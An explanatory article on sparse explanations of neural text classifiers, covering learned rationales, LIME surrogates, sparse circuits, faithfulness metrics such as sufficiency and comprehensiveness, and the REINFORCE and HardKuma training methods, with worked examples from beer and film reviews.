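# Sparse explanations of neural text models: rationales, surrogate models and sparsified parameters

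## Three ways to make an explanation sparse, and how its quality is measured

Neural text models sort reviews, answer questions and write prose by converting text to numbers and passing them through millions or billions of adjustable values called parameters or weights. A full list of these weights would describe a model exactly but wouldn't help a reader understand it. A sparse explanation leaves out most of the input words, most of the terms in a simple formula that imitates the model, or most of the model's internal parts. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for natural language processing (NLP), lists this smallness among the principles of a good explanation, under the name minimality or compactness. If an explanation leaves out something that affected the model's output, it can be easy to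 read but wrong.

### Where the zeros go

Take a film review of thirteen words: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and the ending wonderful." A sentiment classifier, a network that has learned from labelled reviews to tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones, gives it a probability of 0.90 of being positive. (The review and all its probabilities are inventions for illustration.)

One way to explain a model's score, such as 0.90, is to identify the words that support it. A mask is a vector with one entry per word, 1 for keep and 0 for drop. If the mask drops eleven words and keeps only "superb" and "wonderful", those two words are the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, require a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Their system uses one network, the selector, to pick the words and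 a second, the predictor, to predict the label from those words alone.

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which makes many copies of a review with random words missing, records the classifier's output on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results. For the example, the formula might be 0.5, plus 0.3 if "superb" is present, plus 0.3 if "wonderful" is present, minus 0.2 if "thin" is present, with a coefficient of zero for every other word. The total is 0.90, which matches the classifier's output. If "superb" is deleted, the formula drops to 0.60, but the classifier might drop only to 0.78 because "wonderful" keeps it fairly confident. A sum of separate contributions cannot represent the fact that either word is nearly enough on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues require only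 local fidelity, meaning agreement with the classifier near the one input, but a short formula can be inaccurate even there.

The zeros can also go inside the network. A mask over neurons, connections or other components switches most of them off, and if the few that remain can still do a task, they form a circuit for it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with mostly zero weights. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They then searched each model for the smallest set of parts that could do a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. A circuit for the film classifier would describe how it handles reviews in general, whereas the two-word rationale describes only one review.

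### The common objective

All of these methods solve some version of the same problem:

$$\min_z \; \text{loss}(z) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

Here $z$ is the list of mask entries, coefficients or weights, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Adding a word to a rationale is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than $\lambda$. Lei and colleagues use the squared error of the predicted rating plus a penalty for each selected word and another for gaps between selected words. LIME uses the squared difference between the outputs of the surrogate and the classifier, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and replaces the penalty with a hard limit of $K$ nonzero coefficients. Gao and colleagues add the number of kept parts to the error on the task.

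The choice of loss matters for faithfulness. LIME's loss measures disagreement with the model being explained. The loss of Gao and colleagues measures error on the task, so it does not penalize a pruned network that computes the right answers slightly differently from the full network. In the method of Lei and colleagues, the selector and predictor together are the model, so there is no separate original to disagree with.

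The number of non-zero values is hard to minimise by gradient descent, which trains a network by changing each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the objective. Changing a coefficient from 0.30 to 0.29 doesn't change the count, so the gradient of the count is zero. At zero, the count jumps and has no gradient. The alternative is to try every pattern of zeros, but Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, point out that $n$ parameters have $2^n$ patterns. A computer can check the 8,192 possible masks for a thirteen-word text, but a 145-word text, about the average length of the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, has more than $10^{43}$.

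One way around this is to penalize the sum of absolute values (an L1 penalty) instead of the count (an L0 penalty). In linear models this is called the lasso. An L1 penalty has a slope everywhere except at zero, so it pulls every coefficient steadily toward zero. This sets the weak ones to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones. Suppose the loss for a single coefficient $w$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, where $a$ is its value without a penalty. With an L1 penalty strength of 0.1, a coefficient of 0.30 for "superb" becomes 0.20 and one of 0.05 for "acting" becomes zero. An L0 penalty keeps a coefficient at its full value if $a^2/2$ exceeds the penalty strength and drops it otherwise, so at a strength of 0.01 "superb" stays at 0.30 and "acting" is still dropped.

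The L1 penalty therefore understates the influence of every word it retains. LIME avoids this by using the lasso only to choose its $K$ words, then refitting their coefficients without the penalty. Other methods still penalize the number of kept entries but make the mask random, because the expected number changes smoothly with the probabilities of keeping them. Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from sampled masks (the REINFORCE method), while Louizos and colleagues draw the mask from the hard concrete, a distribution designed for this purpose.

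### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have one quality without the other. A copy of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. An explanation made by asking people which words they would rely on is perfectly plausible but has no connection to the model.

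In the film review, most readers would mark "superb" and "wonderful". But the classifier may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data, that reviews mentioning an ending tend to be favourable. A faithful rationale would then contain "ending", and it would look like a mistake. Someone who sees an odd rationale cannot tell whether the explanation is bad or the model is. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction about reoffending alongside such an explanation and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. They argue that this may be the worst case of all.

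They conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who could see whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights accurately described what the model did.

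Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information by definition, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They call for measuring faithfulness by degree and for ways to decide when a method is faithful enough to use. This seems the only workable standard for sparse explanations, which discard information by design.

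### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most common measurements remove words and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of datasets with human-marked rationales, define two of them. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full input $x$, let $r$ be the rationale alone, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input without it:

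$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

The first name is confusing, because a low value is the good one: the rationale alone nearly restores the prediction. A high comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction suffers without the rationale. For the film review, where $m(x)_j$ is 0.90, three possible rationales might give these numbers:

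| Rationale | Probability from rationale alone | Sufficiency | Probability without rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| superb, wonderful | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| plot, ending | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

"Superb" is almost sufficient by itself, so a method that minimises length and prediction error may well select only that word. Comprehensiveness is only 0.12 because the method has missed a second reason, which would have supported the prediction without "superb". A penalty on length encourages this sort of omission whenever a text gives the same evidence twice. Sufficiency is negative in the second row because the rationale also leaves out "thin", and the classifier is more confident without that word.

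Many methods score every word instead of choosing a set. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues average the two measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. On film reviews, they found that attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word, matched human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). A random ranking of the words scored 0.058, because removing almost any words does some damage.

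### What stands in for a removed part

Ablation means removing a part to see what changes, but something has to take the part's place, even if only a gap. One can delete a word, replace it with a neutral mask token or a word from another review, or set its numerical representation to zero. For internal components, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) considers replacements including zero, an average over many inputs, the value from a different input, and a constant chosen by optimisation. Each choice can produce an input or internal state unlike those that occurred in the model's training. For example, "The plot is thin but the acting is and the ending" is ungrammatical, so the 0.25 in the table may partly reflect the classifier's response to broken English.

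Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a network trained to judge the sentiment of single words, whose predictions are explained by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the network's output for the mask token, which never appeared in training. Random starting weights and other incidental choices largely determine that output. Hase and colleagues accept that the replacement caused the change in prediction, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and this one reflects those incidental choices instead.

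The size of the effect depends on what replaces the removed words. When Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in different ways from sentences in film reviews, accuracy with zero vectors fell as much as 10.45 points below accuracy with mask tokens. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show that the choice can also change how good a rationale appears. In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 positive, and the rationale is "gorgeous, seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, while replacing them with words from other texts lowers it to 0.61. An empty input scores 0.50, so the rationale retains 79 per cent of the signal under deletion and 39 per cent under infilling. It also beats 92 per cent of 50 random word sets of the same size under deletion, but only 68 per cent under infilling.

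Across seven language models and four English tasks, the largest gap between the two methods was 44 percentage points. Under deletion, the explanations did worse than random words more than half the time in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method. On this evidence, a sufficiency score is close to uninterpretable without a stated replacement and a random baseline.

Inside a network, replacing a component's output with zero (zero ablation) is usually more disruptive than replacing it with an average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that the components of a transformer, the standard design for language models, read from and write to a shared channel, so a zero from an irrelevant component can disrupt later components that do matter. An average is closer to what those components normally receive.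 In the paper's experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation, so the measured size of a circuit depends partly on the replacement value. Averaging, however, can fail to remove information. If a dataset contains only one prompt of the maximum length, the average at the last position is that prompt's own value, and the information stays in the network.

One could remove the supposedly important features from the training data and retrain, so that incomplete texts are not unfamiliar to the model, but Lyu and colleagues note that the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. Hase and colleagues instead train the model from the start on both full texts and copies with most words missing. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9, but the explanations got worse. On SNLI, a task about whether one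 sentence follows from another, a random search for good rationales in ordinary models reached an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, meaning that a fraction of the words gave slightly more confidence than the whole text. In the models trained on incomplete texts, the same search reached only 15.4, meaning that the rationales gave less confidence than the whole text. Much of the short rationales' apparent success in ordinary models had come from those models' erratic behaviour on fragments.

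### Explaining afterwards or building the explanation in

LIME is a post hoc method, which explains a trained model without changing it. Lei and colleagues build the explanation into the model, which must select a rationale before making a prediction. Post hoc methods work on models already in use and don't reduce their accuracy, but they must run those models on inputs that may be unlike their training data.

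In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) base their case for built-in explanation mainly on the claim that a faithful explanation must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and that training must have covered that kind of intervention. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring words hidden behind mask tokens. The share of hidden words varies from none to all during training, so a missing word is an ordinary input for the model. Its average benchmark score is within roughly 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

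Training of this kind deals with unfamiliar inputs, but it does not establish that a given explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Researchers once made this claim about attention weights, and later experiments cast doubt on it. DeYoung and colleagues regard select-then-predict systems as faithful by construction because the predictor uses only the selected words, so they report no sufficiency or comprehensiveness for these systems. That guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector has read all thirteen words of the review, and the rationale does not explain why it kept two of them.

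## Rationales learned together with the classifier: the beer reviews of 2016

On the website BeerAdvocate, reviewers write a few sentences about a beer and give it separate star ratings for appearance, smell, taste and palate (how it feels in the mouth). Lei and colleagues set out to predict one of these ratings and to mark the words the prediction was based on. In one of their examples, the reviewer gives five stars for appearance, and a good rationale would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Earlier researchers had also trained their models on phrases marked by people. Lei and colleagues used only reviews and ratings, so their model had to learn which words to choose by trying to predict a rating from a small part of the text. Wu (2022), in *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, credits them with introducing this task.

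### Two networks and a mask

The selector consists of two recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a running summary. One runs forwards through the review and the other backwards, so at every word the two summaries together cover the whole review. The selector uses them to compute a probability of keeping each word, and a random draw with that probability determines whether the mask keeps it. The predictor is another recurrent network, which processes only the kept words and converts its final summary into a rating between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for five stars.

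Lei and colleagues built two versions of the selector. With independent selection, the probability of a mask $z$ for a text $x$ is a product of separate probabilities:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid x)$$

Each probability depends on the surrounding text, but the draw for one word has no effect on the draws for the others. If "ruby" and "red-amber" each have a probability of 0.5, the selector will split the pair half the time. With recurrent selection, each draw also depends on the earlier ones:

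$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_t p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

A small additional recurrent layer tracks which words the selector has kept so far. After the selector keeps "ruby", the probability of keeping "red-amber" can rise to nearly 1, and after it keeps "delicious", the probability of keeping a second "delicious" can fall.

### The price of a word and of a gap

Let $y$ be the reviewer's rating and $\hat{y}(z)$ the rating that the predictor computes from the kept words. The cost of a mask is

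$$c(z) = (\hat{y}(z) - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The second term counts the kept words, and the third counts the switches between kept and dropped words. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, identify these as an L0 penalty and a fused lasso. They point out that without such penalties the selector could keep the whole text, making the system an ordinary classifier again.

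For the rationale experiments, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and $\lambda_2$ to twice that. At $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, two masks that each keep six words from the middle of a review incur these penalties:

| Mask | Words kept | Switches | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase of six words | 6 | 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0030 |
| Six isolated words | 6 | 12 | 0.0018 | 0.0072 | 0.0090 |

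The scattered words are worth choosing only if they lower the squared error by more than 0.0060. That is a large reduction, since a predictor that used the full text had an average squared error of 0.0087, equivalent to an error of a little under half a star.

The same arithmetic favors filling short gaps between selected words. Suppose a mask keeps two words and drops the one between them. Keeping that word adds 0.0003 to the penalty for length but removes two switches, which lowers the penalty by 0.0012. Filling a gap of up to three words therefore reduces the total loss, provided the extra words don't disturb the predicted rating. A word can appear in a rationale because it joins two useful words, even if the prediction doesn't depend on it. This makes the rationale easier to read but a less exact record of what the predictor used.

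The training objective also doesn't quite match the requirement that a rationale give nearly the same prediction as the full text. It compares the prediction from the rationale with the reviewer's rating and never uses the prediction from the full text.

### Learning from sampled masks

Because the selector draws its masks at random, training minimises the average cost over all the masks it might draw:

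$$J = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, c(z)$$

This sum has too many terms to compute, so Lei and colleagues estimate its gradient with REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the estimator to several groups in the 1960s.

The derivation takes three steps. Changing the selector's weights $\theta$ changes how likely each mask is, but not what a given mask costs. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

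$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_z c(z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p(z \mid x)$$

This is still a sum over every mask, and sampling cannot estimate it yet, because the terms are no longer weighted by the probabilities of the masks. The derivative of a logarithm puts the weights back. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can replace $\nabla p$ by $p \nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, c(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x)$$

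The right-hand side is now an average over the selector's own masks, so a few samples $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$ are enough for an estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} c(z^{(k)})\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z^{(k)} \mid x)$$

Gradient descent then makes each sampled mask less likely in proportion to its loss, so over many samples low-loss masks become more likely relative to high-loss ones. The predictor can be trained with ordinary gradients on the sampled rationales, because for a fixed mask the loss changes smoothly with the predictor's weights.

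The estimate is correct on average, but single samples can be far off. For example, a word might have a 0.3 probability of being kept, with a cost of 0.010 if it is kept and 0.020 if it is dropped. The selector computes the probability from a score, and the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that score is 0.7 if the draw keeps the word and −0.3 if it drops it. A draw that keeps the word therefore gives an estimate of 0.010 × 0.7 = 0.0070, and a draw that drops it gives 0.020 × (−0.3) = −0.0060. Their probability-weighted average is the true gradient, −0.0021, which is negative because raising the score lowers the expected cost. But the estimate is positive in the 30% of draws that keep the word, and training on those draws makes the selector less likely to keep a word that halves the cost.

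The usual remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the cost. With the average cost of 0.017 as the baseline, the two estimates become −0.0049 and −0.0009. Both now have the right sign, and their average is still −0.0021 because the average of $\nabla \log p$ is always zero. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques only as a possible addition to their method.

The noise is worse for long texts because the loss is a single number for the whole mask, so a useful word sampled with twenty useless ones is penalized along with them. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives the example of a loss that is a sum of $D$ terms, for which the variance of the gradient estimate can grow with the square of $D$. Terms unrelated to a parameter still add noise to its gradient. When Bastings and colleagues tried to make a REINFORCE-trained selector keep a chosen share of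 the text, training was unstable, and some runs ended with every word selected.

### Thinning the beer reviews

McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) introduced the 1,586,259 BeerAdvocate reviews in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. They first paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label which aspect of the beer each sentence discusses in 1,000 reviews. The workers' labels agreed with the first author's in only about 30 per cent of cases, no better than chance. They then hired two people who could answer questions about beer. These two labelled the same reviews independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Lei and colleagues tested their rationales on 994 annotated reviews. The labels record what a sentence is about, but not why the reviewer chose a rating or which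 words express the opinion.

The ratings in a review are correlated, at 63.5 per cent on average and 79.1 per cent between taste and the overall rating. A selector trained to predict the smell rating could therefore do fairly well by keeping remarks about taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted each aspect's rating from the other four, and picked the reviews where the regression was most wrong. They stopped adding reviews when the correlation within the selected set rose sharply. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews for each aspect. They dropped taste from the rationale experiments because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50 per cent.

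If a model trained on ordinary reviews predicted the smell rating from a remark about taste, a rationale containing that remark would be faithful, but it would count as an error against the annotations. By thinning the training data, Lei and colleagues removed this shortcut and made it more likely that a model's real reasons would match the annotators' labels. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the two match on reviews as people write them. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) also reports that the correlations make it difficult to learn rationales from the original data.

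Joint training can settle on the wrong sentences. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), the method of Lei and colleagues, when trained on smell or palate, selected remarks about the beer overall in more than 20 per cent of reviews during each of the first seven passes through the data. The two networks can lock each other into this choice because a predictor that has adapted to overall remarks makes larger errors on sentences about smell, which raises the loss for any mask that switches to them.

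### Precision against the annotated sentences

Precision here is the share of selected words that lie in sentences labelled with the target aspect. Lei and colleagues compared their two selectors with two simpler methods. The first was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier over single words and word pairs, and its rationale was the words and pairs with the largest weights. The second was an attention model, which averaged its internal states using a learned weight for each word, and its rationale was the words with the largest weights. All the methods selected about the same share of the text, 13 per cent for appearance (14 for the recurrent selector) and 7 per cent for smell and palate.

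| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent selector | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

In a review of average length, 7 per cent is about ten words, so roughly two of the ten words selected for palate came from sentences about something else. The SVM did badly partly because it gives "nice" the same weight in a sentence about smell as in one about taste. Recurrent selection added at most 1.5 points to independent selection, though it learned faster. Bastings and colleagues reimplemented the method and got similar results: 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5 per cent. Their own HardKuma masks, which can be trained with ordinary gradients, reached 98.1, 96.8 and 89.8.

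The predicted ratings were almost as accurate as those of the best full-text network, even when the selector kept few words. Lei and colleagues measured this accuracy on models that predicted all the aspects at once from 220,000 reviews. They measured the high precision on different models, one for each aspect, trained on the thinned data.

Precision measures plausibility, so it is high when the selected words lie where a person would look for them. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) states that the selector-predictor design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. A precision score cannot support this claim because it depends only on the masks and the sentence labels, and replacing the predictor with a random number generator after training would not change it.

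Precision is a lenient measure even of plausibility. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) notes that each aspect is often covered by a single sentence with a clear opinion, so a selector can find that sentence from topic words such as "aroma". Every word in the sentence counts as correct, including "the", and a rationale of one word can score 100 per cent. The paper gives an example from a version of the task with only positive and negative labels. The reviewer calls a beer cloudy and "pretty gross" and complains that it has no head and no lacing. The method of Lei and colleagues selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". The whole text is about appearance, so the precision is perfect, but the rationale omits "pretty gross" and the mentions of head and lacing. Fragments like these may also be a sign of encoding, where the predictor can infer the label from the pattern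 of selection. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) was still studying this failure on the same beer reviews.

### Finding similar questions

A second experiment did measure how well the predictor performed with the rationale. Lei and colleagues trained the two networks on AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, to recognise questions that users had marked as similar. For each test question, the system ranked 20 candidates by similarity, using only the selected words. The measure was mean average precision, which is high when the similar questions rank near the top.

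| Text used | Share of words | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Title only | 10.1% | 60.0 |
| Body only | 89.9% | 53.0 |
| Independent selector | 9.7% | 53.6 |
| Recurrent selector | 11.6% | 54.6 |
| Recurrent selector, longer rationales | 32.8% | 55.6 |

Lei and colleagues take the improvement over question bodies as evidence that the selector finds short but important fragments. Some of the rationales contained error messages, which rarely appear in titles and help to identify similar problems. However, the comparison favors the selector, which could also choose words from the title, unlike the body-only baseline. Selecting just the titles would have used slightly fewer words than the recurrent selector did and scored about five points higher, so joint training missed a better rationale of similar length.

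## Masks that ordinary gradients can train: hard concrete and HardKuma

REINFORCE uses only the total loss for each sampled mask, so it doesn't measure how the loss would change if one word counted slightly more or less. Ordinary gradients measure this for every word, but they require mask entries that can change by small amounts, and sampled entries are either 0 or 1. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, changes smoothly, but its output is never exactly 0. A word with a weight of 0.01 therefore still reaches the predictor, which can learn to amplify it.

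Louizos and colleagues constructed a random variable that is often exactly 0 or 1 and otherwise falls in between. They used it to remove neurons from image classifiers, and Bastings and colleagues adapted it to select words.

### Stretching and clipping

The construction starts with a random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and transforms it in three steps:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

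$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$$

$$z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

The first step gives a smooth variable between 0 and 1 with the binary concrete distribution. The second stretches the interval from $\gamma$, below 0, to $\zeta$, above 1. The third sets everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1. The result $z$ has the hard concrete distribution. Training adjusts only $\alpha$, which, as *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, controls the position of the distribution and so the probability of a zero. The fixed values $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$ control its shape, and a lower temperature $\beta$ pushes more draws towards the two ends.

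Louizos and colleagues used $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\beta = 2/3$. With $\log\alpha = 0$, five draws come out as follows:

| $u$ | $s$ | Stretched | Clipped ($z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

All the randomness is in $u$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$. Once $u$ is drawn, $z$ is a deterministic function of $\alpha$, so we can apply the chain rule from the loss back through the network to $z$ and then to $\alpha$. This rearrangement is called the reparameterization trick.

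The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula. The stretched value is zero or less when $s \le -\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$. At that threshold, the ratio $s/(1-s)$ equals $-\gamma/\zeta$. Solving the first equation for $u$ shows that $s$ falls below the threshold when

$$u \le \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta} - \log\alpha\right)$$

Because $u$ is uniform, the right-hand side is itself the probability of a zero. The probability of a non-zero value is the remainder:

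$$P(z \ne 0) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

For the settings in the table, this probability is 0.83. The sum of these probabilities over all entries of a mask is the expected number of non-zero entries, or expected L0. It changes smoothly with every $\alpha$, so training can minimise it directly, and computing it requires no samples. It also avoids the shrinkage of an L1 penalty, because it penalises an entry of 0.9 no more than an entry of 0.1.

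When a draw is clipped, a small change in $\alpha$ does not change $z$, so that draw gives no information about whether the entry helps with the task. Louizos and colleagues don't expect this to be a problem, since the rectified units common in neural networks also have a zero gradient over half their range. But an entry with $\log\alpha = -4.5$ is non-zero in only about 5 per cent of draws, so if training has switched it off by mistake, few draws provide evidence for switching it back on.

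After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and set each entry to the clipped value of $1.2 \times \text{sigmoid}(\log\alpha) - 0.1$, which is zero when $\log\alpha$ is below about −2.4. An entry just under that limit was non-zero in 31 per cent of the training draws, so the final network differs slightly from the one that training optimised. The difference did little harm in their tests. On handwritten digits, they cut the layers of a network from 784, 300 and 100 neurons to 266, 88 and 33. The error was 1.8 per cent, the same as for the three pruning methods they compared it with.

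### The Kumaraswamy version for words

Bastings and colleagues replaced the binary concrete with the Kumaraswamy distribution, another smooth distribution between 0 and 1. It has two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$, and closely resembles the better-known Beta distribution, which they found easier to reason about. The selector reads the text and computes an $a$ and a $b$ for each word. The probability of a value up to $k$ is

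$$F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b$$

and solving $F(k) = u$ for $k$ turns a uniform random number into a sample:

$$k = \left(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}$$

Stretching the sample to an interval from $l$ to $r$ and clipping it gives the HardKuma distribution, with

$$P(z=0) = F\left(\frac{-l}{r-l}\right), \qquad P(z=1) = 1 - F\left(\frac{1-l}{r-l}\right)$$

Bastings and colleagues illustrate the distribution with $a = b = 0.5$, stretched to run from −0.1 to 1.1. The two thresholds are then $0.1/1.2 = 0.083$ and $1.1/1.2 = 0.917$, and the probabilities are

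$$P(z=0) = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{0.083}} \approx 0.16$$

$$P(z=1) = \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{0.917}} \approx 0.21$$

With the remaining probability of 0.64, the mask value lies strictly between 0 and 1. If every word in a ten-word text had these parameters, the expected number of words with a non-zero mask would be $10 \times (1 - 0.157)$, or about 8.4, so without a penalty the mask removes very little.

The expected number of switches between kept and dropped words, which replaces Lei and colleagues' penalty on gaps, also has a formula. If the masks of two neighbouring words are zero with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the chance of a switch is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. In the example this is 0.26 for each of the nine neighbouring pairs, or about 2.4 switches in all.

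At test time, Bastings and colleagues choose the most likely of three outcomes for each word's weight: exactly 0, exactly 1, or something in between. If a value in between is most likely, they use the mean of the unstretched distribution. That is the case for all ten words in the example, where the mean is 0.53, so the predictor would receive each word at about half strength. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero weight as selected. This count doesn't overstate how much the model leaves out, but a reader who sees ten highlighted words can't tell that each had only about half weight.

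### Steering towards a chosen length

A fixed penalty per word gives no direct control over length. Lei and colleagues had to try several values and see how much text each one kept. Because the expected share of selected text, $R$, has a formula, Bastings and colleagues could set a target $r$ and let training find the penalty:

$$\max_\lambda \min_{\phi,\theta} \; \text{loss}(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\,(R(\phi) - r)$$

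Here $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the selector and the predictor, and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty strength that changes during training. Training alternates gradient descent on the weights with gradient ascent on $\lambda$. If the selector keeps 84 per cent of the text and the target is 10 per cent, the bracketed term is 0.74, and each ascent step raises $\lambda$ in proportion to that value. When the share drops below the target, the term becomes negative and $\lambda$ falls.

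The formula for the expected share assumes that the words' masks are independent given the text. For the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues let each mask depend on the earlier ones, as in Lei and colleagues' recurrent selector. They then had to compute each word's probability from sampled earlier masks, which brings some sampling noise back into the penalty.

### Beer ratings, film reviews and sentence pairs

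Bastings and colleagues tested HardKuma on three tasks. On the beer reviews, they measured precision against the annotated sentences. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, they measured how often the network chose the right class out of five, from very negative to very positive. The third task was SNLI, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

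| Task and measure | Share kept | REINFORCE | HardKuma | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, precision | 13% | 94.8% | 98.1% | – |
| Beer smell, precision | 7% | 95.1% | 96.8% | – |
| Beer palate, precision | 7% | 80.5% | 89.8% | – |
| SST, accuracy | about 40% | 42.22% | 45.84% | 47.4% |
| SNLI, accuracy | 8.5% of attention | – | 85.5% | 86.5% |

The explanations became more plausible, with the largest gain in precision for palate, where the share of selected words that were wrong fell from about two in ten to one in ten. The predicted beer ratings were also more accurate than with REINFORCE when the selector kept little text. The two methods became similarly accurate as the selector kept more, and predictions from the full text were still the most accurate.

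On SST, HardKuma matched the full-text network on the validation sentences once it kept about 40 per cent of the words, but it was 1.6 points behind on the test sentences. That is eight words of a 20-word sentence, which is not very compact. Bastings and colleagues used SST's sentiment labels for single words to see which words the selectors dropped. When both methods kept about a quarter of the text, HardKuma had dropped relatively more of the neutral words.

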